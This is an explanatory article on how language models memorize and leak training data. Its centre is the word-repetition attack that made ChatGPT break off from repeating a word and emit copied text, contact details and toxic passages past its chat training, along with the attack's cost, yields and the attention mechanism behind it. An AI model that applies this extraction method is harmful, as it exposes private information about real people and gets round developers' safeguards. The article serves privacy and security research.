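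Developers have a commercial reason to over-train models. For a given amount of computing power, one combination of model size and amount of training text gives the best result, and a model is over-trained if it has seen more text than this. Over-training costs more at the start but produces a smaller model of the same quality, which is cheaper to run for millions of users. LLaMA, which is over-trained by this standard, leaks more training data than OPT, which is under-trained. High-quality text is limited, so long training runs tend to repeat the same documents. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained ChatGPT's model this way, but OpenAI has not said whether it did.

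They also ran their attack on models that other researchers had trained for between 1 and 44 passes over parts of C4, a collection of English web pages. The share of the training set that they could extract rose with the number of passes. But the total amount of training was held constant, so the model trained for 44 passes had a training set one forty-fourth the size of the one-pass model's. The share would therefore rise even if every model memorized the same number of passages. The result is good evidence that repeating a document in training makes it easier to extract, but weaker evidence that repetition increases the total amount of memorized text.

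*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that researchers have overrated the danger of verbatim copying from pre-training data, especially for text that appears fewer than four times. It reasons that developers make few passes over very large, varied datasets, and that exact extraction usually needs a lot of repetition. The GPT-Neo results support the point about repetition, but the point about few passes does not fit over-trained models, or even GPT-2. The paper also cites the 2020 GPT-2 study as evidence that the risk is small, although Carlini and colleagues concluded in that study that extraction was a practical threat. Text that appears on only one page can still be repeated within that page, as the 87-character string was.

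### Differences between model families

Larger models generally leak more than smaller ones in the same family. The rate rises from 0.294% to 0.789% between the 7- and 65-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, and from 0.069% to 0.122% between Falcon 7B and Falcon 40B. Size is a poor guide when comparing different families, since Mistral 7B leaks at four times the rate of Falcon 40B. Nasr and colleagues also found no clear link between how much a model leaked and its scores on six standard benchmarks.

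The reference corpus may account for some of RedPajama's measured lead over LLaMA. AUXDATASET includes the RedPajama collection, so a search can find nearly everything the RedPajama models copy, but it probably misses more of what LLaMA copies.

That doesn't help to explain the large gap between Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. Falcon was trained partly on RefinedWeb, and Mistral's developers have disclosed nothing about their training data, so if the corpus favours either model, it should be Falcon. Differences in training length and data cleaning are more likely causes.

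OPT is the least clear case. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that an OPT model with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller share of passages from The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. OPT's developers had used an altered version of The Pile, with some sources added, others dropped and duplicates removed. This curation might have reduced memorization, or OPT might have memorized different passages from the ones tested, and the researchers could not tell which without the training data. The 2023 search covered much more text and still found little that OPT had memorized, which makes the second explanation less likely. But OPT was also under-trained, and that alone could have lowered its rate.

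### Copying without an attack

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how much base models copy their training data when nobody is trying to make them. They used three models with fully public training data, including the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and checked every output against the complete training set. They gave the models no prompt, a single common word, or an ordinary sentence that did not occur in the training data. For comparison, they used the first 50 tokens of real training documents as prompts.

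When the models were prompted with ordinary sentences, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more, compared with 14 to 52 when the prompt was a real document opening. With no prompt, in three of the four pairings of a model with a training collection, the models reproduced at least as much training text as they did from real openings, by a measure that allows near copies. OLMo 3 reproduced nearly three times as much, the only statistically significant difference of the three. Most of it was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data.

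A model with nothing to respond to tends to produce text that appeared very often in its training data, while a sentence on a particular subject makes such text less likely. Base models also copy little when the prompt is an ordinary sentence, so a low rate of copying in everyday conversation would not show that chat training had removed any memorized text.

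## Why ChatGPT appeared not to reproduce its training data

Short random prompts had made every base model output text copied from its training data, so in 2023 Nasr and colleagues tried them on gpt-3.5-turbo. Because a chat model answers a message instead of continuing it, they asked the model to write out five tokens from Wikipedia and then continue. One set was "glthumb|350", apparently a scrap of Wikipedia's code for placing images. The model wrote out the tokens, then added a greeting and an offer of help.

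The researchers collected 50 million tokens of ChatGPT's replies and searched AUXDATASET for them. Only 0.02% of the tokens were in a 50-token match, which is about 10,000 tokens, or at most 200 separate passages. The rate was 0.031% for the smallest open model in the study, OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, and at least 0.85% for the instruct model. By this test, ChatGPT's model was the safest the researchers had examined.

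In a test that Nasr and colleagues published in 2025, with 1,000 prompts per model, about 3 of gpt-3.5-turbo's outputs contained a match, compared with about 10 of gpt-4's and 48 of the instruct model's.

### What the template and the training each prevent

Because of the chat template, users can ask gpt-3.5-turbo to continue a text but cannot make it start writing from the middle of a sentence. If OpenAI had let them send raw text, this barrier would have disappeared without any change to the model's parameters.

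Chat training affects how the model responds when asked to continue a text. Nasr and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo the opening of a description of the BBC, which broke off just before the number of staff, and asked it to write out the words and continue. The model treated the unfinished sentence as a badly worded question. It apologized, replied that the user had not given complete information about the staff, and began to explain what it knew as of September 2021. The researchers later showed that the model had memorized the passage, so even a user who supplied the exact opening words would not have obtained the rest this way.

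The two barriers depend on each other. The marker for the assistant's turn leads to a greeting or an apology only because chat training taught the model what usually follows it. A base model would treat the same marker as unfamiliar text. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues attributed the low rate first to alignment, and a page later to alignment and chat templates together. Sending gpt-3.5-turbo the same prompts without markers would have shown how much each contributed, but only OpenAI could have done that.

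### Other explanations for the low rate

A low rate on random prompts has at least five possible causes, and they differ in what else they predict.

| Explanation | What else it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model memorized little in the first place | Little copying from any prompt, and little from the instruct model if both share a base model |
| The model is small | Weak performance on difficult tasks |
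| OpenAI's service filters out copied text | Replies that stop in mid-sentence or return an error |
| The chat template blocks continuation | Much more copying when the same model receives raw text |
| Chat training changed the model | Copying that returns when something disrupts the assistant's usual behaviour, if the text is still there, and no copying from any prompt if it is gone |

The instruct model's rate of copying training data is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's models of that period memorized little. Nasr and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo was very unlikely to be a small model, given how well it performed. Small size would not be enough to explain its low rate of copying anyway, because GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters and copied nearly seven times as much.

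There is little evidence for a filter. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) noticed that OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence and that Google's Gemini 1.5 sometimes returned an error labelled "recitation". But they tested later models, and a filter that cuts off copied text would not produce the greeting and apology that Nasr and colleagues received.

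The best evidence that chat training and the template can produce such a low rate comes from Llama 2, because Meta released both the base model and the chat model. In the run of 1,000 prompts, 4.11% of the tokens from the 70-billion-parameter base model were part of a match, and none of the chat model's were. The two models are the same size and had the same pre-training, so the conversion into a chat model is the obvious cause. With only 1,000 outputs, the chat model's true rate could still be up to about 0.3% of outputs. The comparison also doesn't show whether the conversion removed the memorized text from Llama 2 or only kept it out of the replies.

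### Why a low rate cannot tell removed from hidden

The test can do little to answer that question, as a short calculation shows. Converting a base model into a chat model could have left copying unchanged, removed the memorized text, or hidden the text by leaving it in the parameters but keeping it out of replies. Suppose, for illustration, that these three possibilities start out equally likely, and that a rate as low as 0.02% would occur 2% of the time if copying were unchanged, 99% of the time if the text were removed, and 90% of the time if it were hidden.

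Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed result, then rescales the products so that they add up to one:

| Possibility | Before the test | Chance of a low rate | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 1% |
| Removed | 1/3 | 0.99 | 0.330 | 52% |
| Hidden | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 47% |

The test all but eliminates the first possibility, but it moves the odds that the memorized data was removed rather than hidden only from 1:1 to 1.1:1. Collecting ten times as many tokens wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise measurement of a rate that is about the same in either case.

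A prompt designed to get around the chat behaviour is much more informative if it works than if it fails. Suppose it has a 30% chance of producing a lot of memorized text if the text is hidden, and a 1% chance if the text is gone. Success would move the odds to about 27 to 1 that the text is hidden. Failure would move them only to about 1.6 to 1 that it is gone, because most such prompts would fail either way.

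The rate of matches with training data was not zero, which is weak evidence that the memorized text was hidden rather than removed. If it had been removed completely, only predictable strings should match, but gpt-3.5-turbo still produced about 10,000 matching tokens. However, some of them may have been predictable strings, and partial removal would also leave some copying.

### What the instruct model can stand for

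Nasr and colleagues described the instruct model differently in the two versions of their paper. In 2023 they called it "still aligned" but much closer to a base model, because it is not conversational. In 2025 they presented it as a similar model without alignment, while still describing it as instruction-tuned. They reported no new evidence about how OpenAI had trained it.

The meaning of the 0.85% rate depends on whether the instruct model had some training that discourages copying. If it did, the base model probably copies more than that, and turning it into ChatGPT had a larger effect than the comparison suggests. If it didn't, 0.85% may be close to the base model's rate, though instruction tuning could have shifted it in either direction.

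Results from the instruct model show that an OpenAI model of the same generation readily copied web text. They also show that the random-prompt attack and the search of AUXDATASET both worked on an OpenAI model, so a faulty test does not explain the low figure for gpt-3.5-turbo. But they do not measure gpt-3.5-turbo before alignment, and nobody outside OpenAI has measured the unreleased base model. Nasr and colleagues regretted this in 2023, since they thought the base model might have been easy to audit.

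### Copying in ordinary use

Few users would type five random tokens from Wikipedia, so the 0.02% figure is weak evidence of what people see in everyday chats. It is also a poor estimate of the most an attacker could extract. Researchers increasingly measure these two things separately, and Barmina and colleagues call them propensity (what a model tends to do) and capability (what someone can make it do).

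Aerni and colleagues studied how often chat models reproduce existing text in response to ordinary requests. They wrote or collected 3,696 such requests covering 15 tasks, including travel posts, tutorials, essays and book reviews, and sent them to eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They then searched a version of AUXDATASET with text up to March 2022 for passages of at least 50 characters from the answers, excluding text that appeared in the prompt. Fifty characters is roughly a quarter to a third of the length of a 50-token match.

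On average, between 7% and 15% of a model's text lay in such matches, with Google's Gemini models lowest and Claude 3 Opus highest. Requests for explanation or information produced at least three times as much overlap as requests for creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. Much of this overlap is not troubling. One match was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which two people could easily write independently. Others were distinctive enough to appear on only a handful of web pages.

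Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of outputs contained a matching string of 100 characters and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000, so fewer than one in forty would have passed a 50-token test. In the most extreme cases, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code from a tutorial on setting up a web server.

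The researchers used two controls to find out how much of the overlap came from memorization. They asked the models for news articles about events before and after their training cutoffs, and the overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. This control is imperfect because the models could still draw on older articles when writing about later events, and it used only 20 prompts of each kind. The other control was human writing from after the cutoffs, made up of 1,000 short stories and 1,000 explanations from Reddit and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. The median human text had no overlap, while the median for some models was as high as 7.5%.

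Film reviews were an exception, with a human average above 7%. The researchers checked the 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text and found that 101 were copies of older IMDb reviews and 21 came from other websites. Because some people had plagiarized, the comparison probably understates the difference between models and people who write their own text.

Aerni and colleagues also analysed about 73,000 replies from two public collections of real conversations, including some 30,000 from gpt-3.5-turbo, and found similar rates of overlap. This does not contradict the 0.02% result, which comes from counting 50-token strings in replies to meaningless prompts. Aerni and colleagues counted 50-character strings, many of them stock phrases, in answers to real requests.

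Barmina and colleagues used the stricter threshold of 50 tokens in their tests of base models. When prompted with an everyday sentence, the models produced a match of that length in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs. When the researchers sampled ten outputs per sentence, 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences produced at least one match. They warn against applying these results to chat models, since chat training could make copying in ordinary use more or less likely.

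### Which rate matters for which harm

For some harms, the rate of copying in ordinary use is the right one to measure. Aerni and colleagues consider a user who asks for original text, receives somebody else's, and unknowingly publishes it. That user never attacked the model, so a study of attacks would not reveal how often this happens. OpenAI has argued that extraction methods break its usage policies and that copying is otherwise rare, and ordinary chats are the natural place to check the second claim.

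Ordinary use also matters in the copyright cases that news publishers and authors have brought against OpenAI. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, describes a January 2026 court order requiring the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had wanted to produce only those involving the plaintiffs' works, but the magistrate judge held that the others were also relevant, because fair use depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals in the market.

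PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in October that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in those 20 million chats. That is 0.00012%, a rate that Rijo (2026) had already described as disputed in *Explaining regurgitation*. The figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, and it counts chats, so it cannot be compared with the 0.02% of tokens. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reports in its article *New York Times* that the publishers want the judge to declare the sample unreliable and accuse OpenAI of replacing millions of the conversations in it. OpenAI calls the accusations false. Even if the rate is right, a billion chats would contain about 1,200 verbatim outputs.

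Averages are much less useful for private information, where one successful extraction does the damage, however rarely the text comes up in normal conversation. Barmina and colleagues likewise point out that a low propensity score is not evidence that any particular document is safe. The relevant figure is how much a determined person can extract, which neither ordinary chats nor random five-token prompts measure for ChatGPT.

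## The word-repetition attack on ChatGPT and what it recovered

On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved very oddly if the prompt contained something like "and then say poem poem poem". He and his colleagues realized that the output contained memorized text on 31 July, when they compared it with The Pile and found long sequences of words in both.

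Other people noticed the same behaviour in early August. Nasr and colleagues cite a Twitter post by the user nostalgebraist as one example, and remark that these people, like themselves at first, had not realized that the model was reproducing training data. This is easy to miss because the output reads like part of a book review or a legal notice, which a language model could well have composed, and only a search of a large text collection shows that it was copied.

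The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August, waited the standard 90 days for disclosing software flaws, and published on 28 November. They also told the developers of the open models they had studied. OpenAI had taken some action by then, because ChatGPT refused the prompt when the reporter who wrote 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* tried it. The researchers reported the attack in both the 2023 preprint and the 2025 conference paper, and several figures differ between the two.

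### From repetition to copied text

The published prompt instructs the model to repeat a word forever, then gives the word "poem" 50 times. gpt-3.5-turbo writes "poem" several hundred times, then stops and writes something unrelated.

The 2025 paper defines divergence as a response in which the model first performs the repetitive task correctly, then departs from it and continues generating text. This excludes refusals and replies that repeat the word until the model reaches the length limit. The researchers could also cause divergence without telling the model to continue "forever", and they often saw it diverge after fewer than 200 repetitions.

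The model draws each token at random from its probabilities, so the text after the repetition differs between attempts. An attacker can send the same prompt thousands of times, discard the repeated words and search the remainder for copied passages, which requires only a paid account. Cooper (2024), a co-author of the preprint, reports in the dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* that the model diverged almost every time. The text after the break contained training data in a fraction of those cases, and much of the rest was nonsense.

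A transcript in the preprint shows copied text mixed with invented text. The researchers asked the model to repeat the word "book", and after the repetitions it produced several pages in the style of a book blog, with star-less ratings, publication dates and a request to buy the blogger a coffee. One sentence, listing the series written by the children's author Holly Black, matches existing web text over a long stretch. Other parts look improvised. In a plot summary of a fantasy novel, for example, the heroine is torn "between Fowler and a soldier named Fowler". A reader without a reference collection could not easily tell the copied sentences from the invented ones.

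In a small independent check, 404 Media searched for passages the researchers had published and found several on the open web. The reporter also found the run of repeated "book"s, at the same length, in a children's book of maths problems. That match is a coincidence, and the researchers exclude such matches by counting only high-entropy strings.

### How much the attack recovered

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported extracting over 10,000 unique memorized examples from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. In the 2025 version of the paper, they reported 27,171 for the same $200 but still wrote "more than 10,000" in the introduction, and they did not explain the increase. The two statements are compatible, and the higher number may come from a different rule for counting distinct strings, but it is safer to quote each figure with its version.

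Some of the extracted examples counted as unique contain the same text. Four of the hundred longest include the same note about the silent-film actor Harry Carey. The longest example, a website's terms of service, has more than 4,000 characters. Several hundred are longer than 1,000 characters, and thousands are short.

ChatGPT emitted over 93% of the memorized strings just once, about 4% twice, and only 0.05% ten times or more, so the attack was evidently not recovering the same few licences over and over. GPT-2, by contrast, had produced one streaming site's user guidelines several hundred times when Carlini and colleagues sampled it without a prompt.

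The researchers reported that the attack made gpt-3.5-turbo emit training data about 150 times as often as random Wikipedia prompts had, and about three times as often as the instruct model did with those prompts. Since the earlier rate was 0.02% of output tokens, the new one must be about 3%. That is twice the rate of RedPajama's 7-billion-parameter model, which had the highest rate in the billion-token tests, but below the 4.11% that the base version of Llama 2 70B reached in a run of 1,000 prompts. The attack's rate exceeded 5% in its strongest configuration.

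Both multiples depend on the baseline. In the same run of 1,000 prompts, gpt-3.5-turbo's rate was 0.08% and the instruct model's was 2.48%. Against those baselines, the attack raised the chat model's rate nearly 40-fold and exceeded the instruct model's by only about a fifth. The 0.08% comes from about three outputs, so the 150-fold figure, which is based on 50 million tokens, is more reliable. The attack clearly brought the chat model up to the level of the non-conversational instruct model, but whether it went well beyond that level is uncertain.

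The 3% is a share of the text the model produced under attack. Cooper's dissertation says at one point that ChatGPT "extractably memorizes nearly 3% of its training data", but the experiments don't support that reading. The researchers recovered several megabytes, and 404 Media puts the training data of the earlier GPT-3 at between many hundreds of gigabytes and a few dozen terabytes.

### The choice of word

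In the 2023 experiments, the attack worked only with words that the model processes as a single token. Words split into two or three tokens never caused the model to diverge, so they never led to copied text. The model either alternated correctly between the tokens for as long as it ran or replied that following the request "would not be productive". *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) later traced the failure to repeat a single token in several open models to the way they detect the first token of their input.

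The yield varied widely even among single tokens. The researchers tried just over a hundred, including common words, single letters and punctuation marks. "Company" and "one" produced the most memorized strings, while "know", "thing" and "to" produced almost none. "Company" produced more than 164 times as many as "know", but the exact ratio means little because the best words produced roughly 2,000 strings each, which leaves only about a dozen for a word like "know". "Poem", the word in the published example, ranked in the lower half.

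The choice of repeated word affects how often the model diverges and how much text it copies from its training data when it does. The researchers did not find a rule that predicts either.

Because of this spread, an auditor who tested repetition only with "know", sending the prompt a few hundred times, would probably have found no memorized text and might have ruled the problem out. An attacker can spend a few dollars comparing words and the rest of the budget on the best one.

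The repeated word also influences the output. Prompts with "book" or "poem" produced paragraphs from novels and complete poems, and sexually explicit words made explicit text more likely. But an attacker could not use the prompt to ask for a particular document or a particular person's details. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues left open whether a stronger prompt might allow that.

### What kind of text came out

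Most of the recovered text is ordinary web content. 404 Media identified pieces of CNN articles, Goodreads pages, WordPress blogs, fan wikis, Wikipedia, programming answers from Stack Overflow, legal disclaimers, reader comments and a casino wholesaler's website. One of the longest passages is the disclaimer that an investment research firm attaches to its reports.

The attack recovered the full text of Edgar Allan Poe's 1845 poem "The Raven", which is long out of copyright, unlike some of the other recovered text. It also recovered verbatim paragraphs from novels, the complete abstract of a *Nature* paper, and bibliographic entries for hundreds of other papers. The recovered code was mostly short fragments of JavaScript that seem to have entered the training set by mistake, left over from poorly cleaned web pages.

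The model also produced an exact bitcoin address, which is as hard to guess as the random characters in the web links it reproduced. It produced boilerplate too, including the copyright notices at the top of software files.

In several cases the model joined two memorized texts into one, such as the GPL and the MIT licence, two widely used software licences. The search identifies each half as a copy if it is long enough, but it cannot detect that the combination is false. A merged licence is fairly harmless, but a merged pair of biographies could attribute one person's history to another, as GPT-2 had done with a murder case.

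The researchers also checked the extracted samples for offensive material with the Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, and 133 outputs scored above 50%. These included violent, vulgar and pornographic passages, along with text from dating sites. OpenAI trains its chat models to avoid producing such text in conversation, so the prompt got around more than one kind of restriction. The researchers caution that automated tools like this one are not fully reliable.

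### Two measures of personal data

In the example that drew the most press attention, the model repeated "poem" a few hundred times and then wrote out the email signature of a real company founder, including contact details. In the preprint, the researchers report recovering personal information about dozens of people.

The two versions of the paper also estimate how often this happens, and their figures measure different things:

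| | 2023 preprint | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs examined | 15,000 | 15,309 |
| What counted | Phone and fax numbers, email and physical addresses, social media handles, web addresses, names and birthdays | Phone numbers and email addresses |
| How the researchers found it | Pattern-matching rules and a language model | Pattern-matching rules |
| Check against AUXDATASET | Yes | None described |
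| Share of outputs | 16.9% | 9.5% (1,455 outputs) |

The preprint's figure is higher at least partly because its definition of personal information is much wider. It counts web addresses, including links to shops or newspapers that identify nobody. But the preprint is stricter about evidence, because the researchers discarded anything they could not find in AUXDATASET. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% passed that test, so the model had presumably made up the details in most of the others. The 2025 figure may include invented phone numbers and addresses.

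The check is less conclusive than a 50-token match because it shows only that a detail exists somewhere in nine terabytes of web text. That is good evidence that the model copied an email address, but weak evidence that it copied a common name or a birthday, since one generated by chance could also have a match in so large a collection.

A share of 16.9% is about 2,500 of the 15,000 outputs. That is hard to reconcile with "dozens of individuals" unless most of the flagged details were less personal. Many were probably the published contact details of businesses and organizations. Neither version explains how the researchers chose the outputs they examined. If they examined only outputs that already contained copied text, the share among all attempts would be lower.

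The word-repetition attack repeatedly made ChatGPT output a person's contact details that nobody had asked for, despite the chat model's training to avoid such disclosures. Everything the researchers could verify was already in public web collections, because those were the only texts they could check against. Their method could not show whether the model would also leak material that was never public. The experiments therefore support a more limited claim than 404 Media's headline summary that ChatGPT "is full of sensitive private information".

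### The estimate of a gigabyte

An attacker with a larger budget would have found more. In the preprint's introduction, the researchers mentioned over ten times as much, but they preferred a total of about a gigabyte to their Good-Turing estimate.

This figure assumes that ChatGPT follows the growth curve of GPT-Neo 6B, which would bring it to hundreds of millions of 50-token strings. The conversion to a gigabyte works only because the strings in a long copied passage overlap, so 200 million strings correspond to about 200 million tokens, or a gigabyte at five characters per token. The same number of strings from separate passages would take up about 50 times as much space.

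Two observations support a large total and rule out a small, nearly exhausted store of memorized text. Over the range that the researchers sampled, the count of new strings from gpt-3.5-turbo grew faster than that of any open model and showed hardly any sign of levelling off. In addition, 93% of the strings appeared only once.

They are much weaker evidence of where the curve would end. Several megabytes of recovered text is well under a hundredth of a gigabyte, and the early part of such a curve is nearly straight whatever happens later. Pythia 1.4B, for example, led GPT-Neo 6B for about the first 60 billion tokens, then fell behind. The borrowed curve also comes from a base model that received millions of different prompts. The attack on ChatGPT used one kind of prompt with a limited set of words, so it may reach only part of what the model has stored, or start recovering the same text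 again sooner.

The estimate could also be too low. It covers only text that AUXDATASET contains, and the researchers expected the true total to be higher. Other prompts might extract passages that this one cannot. Because the estimate could be wrong in either direction by an unknown amount, a gigabyte is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude. The 2025 paper drops the figure and claims only that dedicated adversaries could extract far more than the researchers did.

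The expense would not have deterred a serious attacker. If $200 buys five megabytes of training data, a gigabyte would cost $40,000 at a constant yield, and more as the attack increasingly recovered text it had already extracted.

### Divergence in other models

At the time of the discovery, the researchers knew of no other production model that the attack worked on. To find out whether ChatGPT was unusual, they gave the same task to 12 open models from the Falcon, OPT, LLaMA, OpenLLaMA, RedPajama, Mistral and Pythia families. All 12 diverged, but at very different rates. Pythia 1.4B diverged in 85.3% of attempts, and OPT 1.3B, which is almost the same size, in 32.3%.

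But repeating a word almost never made the open models output memorized text. It worked in less than 0.05% of cases for the two Pythia models and less than 0.14% for LLaMA 65B. The same models had leaked readily when Nasr and colleagues prompted them with short random excerpts from Wikipedia. In that test, 0.453% of Pythia 1.4B's output tokens and 0.789% of LLaMA 65B's were part of memorized text. If the outputs are of similar length, the share of outputs with a match is at least as large as the share of tokens in matches. The random prompts therefore extracted memorized text at least nine times as often as repetition did from Pythia 1.4B, and more than five times as often from LLaMA 65B.

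The attack is therefore not a general method for extracting memorized text. The 12 models are all base models, which have no assistant behavior to break out of, and an attacker can already make them continue any text directly. This explains why the repetition prompt had no advantage over random ones, but not why it did so much worse, or why ChatGPT reproduced so much text after it diverged and LLaMA so little. According to *Retracing the Past* (2025), the signals that distinguish divergence into memorized text from meaningless divergence are poorly understood.

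Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out after the first paper, is the only other production model for which the researchers give detailed results. It diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts. Of the tokens in those divergent outputs, 0.35% were copies, from 23 different documents. The queries cost $113, or nearly $5 per document, compared with less than a cent for each of the 27,171 examples from ChatGPT.

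The Gemini result is harder to interpret because the researchers report no rate for Gemini under random prompts. The 0.35% is about an eighth of ChatGPT's rate under attack and well above ChatGPT's rate without it, but Gemini's rate without the attack could have been lower or about the same. The researchers may also have detected a smaller share of Gemini's copying than of ChatGPT's, since the four sources in their reference collection date from 2023 or earlier. Gemini 1.5 sometimes returned a "recitation" error in tests by Aerni and colleagues, so a filter may have cut off some copied passages before the researchers could count them.

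The 2025 paper reports that the prompt did not work on gpt-4, but does not say whether gpt-4 refused, kept repeating the word or diverged into text that matched nothing. However, *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), from the file-storage company Dropbox, reported a new way to extract training data with repeated tokens that affected both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Breitenbach and Wood told OpenAI in January 2024, and OpenAI confirmed the vulnerability and patched it.

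## Why repeating one token makes a model break off

Nasr and colleagues used the instruct model to study how a run of repetitions ends, because OpenAI's service reported token probabilities for that model but not for gpt-3.5-turbo. They measured the probability that the model would repeat a word once more after a given number of repeats, taking the median over 40 words. For one-token words, the probability was still about 90% at 250 repeats, then fell rapidly to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99% after several thousand repeats.

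Even when the probability of another repeat is 90%, the run will probably end soon, because the chance of twenty more repeats is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For words of several tokens, the true probability must be far above 99%, since at 99% a run would last only about a hundred words on average. The task is the same however many tokens a word has, so the failure comes from how the model processes an unbroken run of identical tokens, not from repetition in general. ChatGPT showed the same pattern, diverging only on one-token words.

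### The end-of-document hypothesis

Nasr and colleagues suspected that the cause was how developers feed text to a model during pre-training. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, known as packing. Developers join all the documents end to end, with a special boundary token between them, and cut the result into sequences of equal length. One sequence may contain the end of a recipe, a boundary token and the start of a court ruling. The recipe doesn't help predict the ruling, so the model learns to ignore whatever comes before a boundary token.

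If a user could put the end-of-text token into a prompt, the model might disregard the prompt and start writing a new document. OpenAI's API doesn't let users insert that token, but the researchers hypothesized that several hundred copies of an ordinary token have a similar effect.

To test it they needed a model whose internal workings they could inspect, and they chose Meta's LLaMA 7B, which also breaks off when repeating a token. Models of this type hold a long list of numbers, the internal state, for each token in the input, and update these states in a series of layers. Information passes between tokens through an operation called attention. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from every token's state. The score sᵢⱼ measures how well the query of token i matches the key of token j, and the output for token i is a weighted average of values:

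outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ , with αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Both sums run over the tokens up to and including i, because a token cannot attend to later tokens. The weights α are positive and add up to one. Each layer computes many such averages in parallel, in units called heads.

Nasr and colleagues compared the last-layer queries of repeated tokens in LLaMA with the query of its beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of the input and corresponds to OpenAI's boundary token. As the repeats accumulated, their queries quickly came to point in nearly the same direction as the beginning-of-sequence query. This did not happen in text sampled normally from the model. Similar internal states lead to similar predictions, so after many repeats the model may predict the next token much as it would at the start of a document.

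This is good evidence of a resemblance, but it comes from a model that broke off without emitting any training data. It also doesn't explain how a run of ordinary words comes to resemble a start-of-input marker.

### How a model marks its first token

Yona and colleagues traced the resemblance to attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the input, that receive far more attention than their content warrants. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that in inputs of 4,096 tokens, the first token received a very large share of the last token's attention, often more than half, in all but the two lowest layers.

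The first token does not have to be important to become a sink, since Gu and colleagues found sinks even when they fed models random tokens. They attribute sinks at least partly to the rule that attention weights must add up to one. A head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and weight on the first token adds little to the head's output because that token's value vector is small. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention that lacks this rule, no sinks appeared.

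Yona and colleagues worked out how the sink forms, mainly in LLaMA-2 7B. In the first layer, a token's query and key are almost at right angles, so it gives itself a low score and attends mostly to other tokens. The first token has no others to attend to. All of its attention goes to itself, and its output is simply its own value vector, where every later token gets a mixture. The difference leaves a mark on the first token's state. The mark is so clear that the researchers found one neuron whose activity separated first tokens from later ones without error. (Neurons are the units that process each token's state between one attention step and the next.)

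In the next layer, one or two other neurons respond to the mark by adding very large values to the first token's state. The researchers call these sink neurons. Later layers then direct much of their attention to the token with the enlarged state. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found the same timing in LLaMA-2 7B, where the size of the first token's state and the attention it receives both jump at around the second layer.

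None of these steps depends on a token's position. The first layer marks any token that has only its own value to average. Normally this is just the first token, but it also happens in a run of identical tokens. The fortieth "poem" can attend to thirty-nine others, but they all carry the same value, so the average is that value too. If the run is long enough to outweigh the rest of the prompt, the first layer marks the repeated tokens and the sink neurons enlarge those tokens' states. Yona and colleagues found that repeated copies of "the" drew about as much attention in the middle layers as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

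### The convergence theorem

Yona and colleagues also proved that this must eventually happen. When a fixed prompt is followed by n copies of one token, the model's state at the last copy approaches, as n grows, the state it would have if that token were its entire input, so the state eventually carries no sign that there was a prompt.

The proof relies on a limit to how uneven attention can be. Within a given model, the scores have a bounded range, so no token can receive more than a fixed multiple of an equal share. A prompt of k tokens therefore has a total share that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. After one layer, the gap between the two states comes from an attention difference of at most

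2 r k e^δ / n,

where r is the length of the longest value vector and δ reflects the range of the scores. Deeper layers start from states that are already close together, and the argument carries through them.

An example with a 20-token prompt shows how quickly the prompt loses influence. The middle column assumes that all tokens have equal attention scores, so after n repeated tokens the prompt's share of attention is 20/(20 + n). The last column assumes that the model weights each prompt token ten times as heavily as a repeated one.

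| Repeats | Prompt's share, equal scores | Prompt's share, tenfold weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 80% |
| 250 | 7% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 17% |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

Real scores are unequal and vary between heads, so these percentages are not predictions for any model, but they show why two models could need very different numbers of repeats.

The theorem holds in the limit of infinite repetition, but the effect appears at ordinary lengths. Yona and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 a short prompt followed by up to 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". As the number of copies grew, the output of the first attention layer moved steadily closer to its output for the word alone.

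This gives a reason why a repetition suddenly ends. A model whose state matches that of a lone "poem" predicts what would follow "poem" at the start of a document, which is rarely another "poem". It would also help explain why the repeated word influences the text that follows. When Yona and colleagues had LLaMA-1 repeat "company", it went on to write that the company was a leading provider of cost-effective solutions. ChatGPT's imitation of a book blog after the word "book" fits this pattern.

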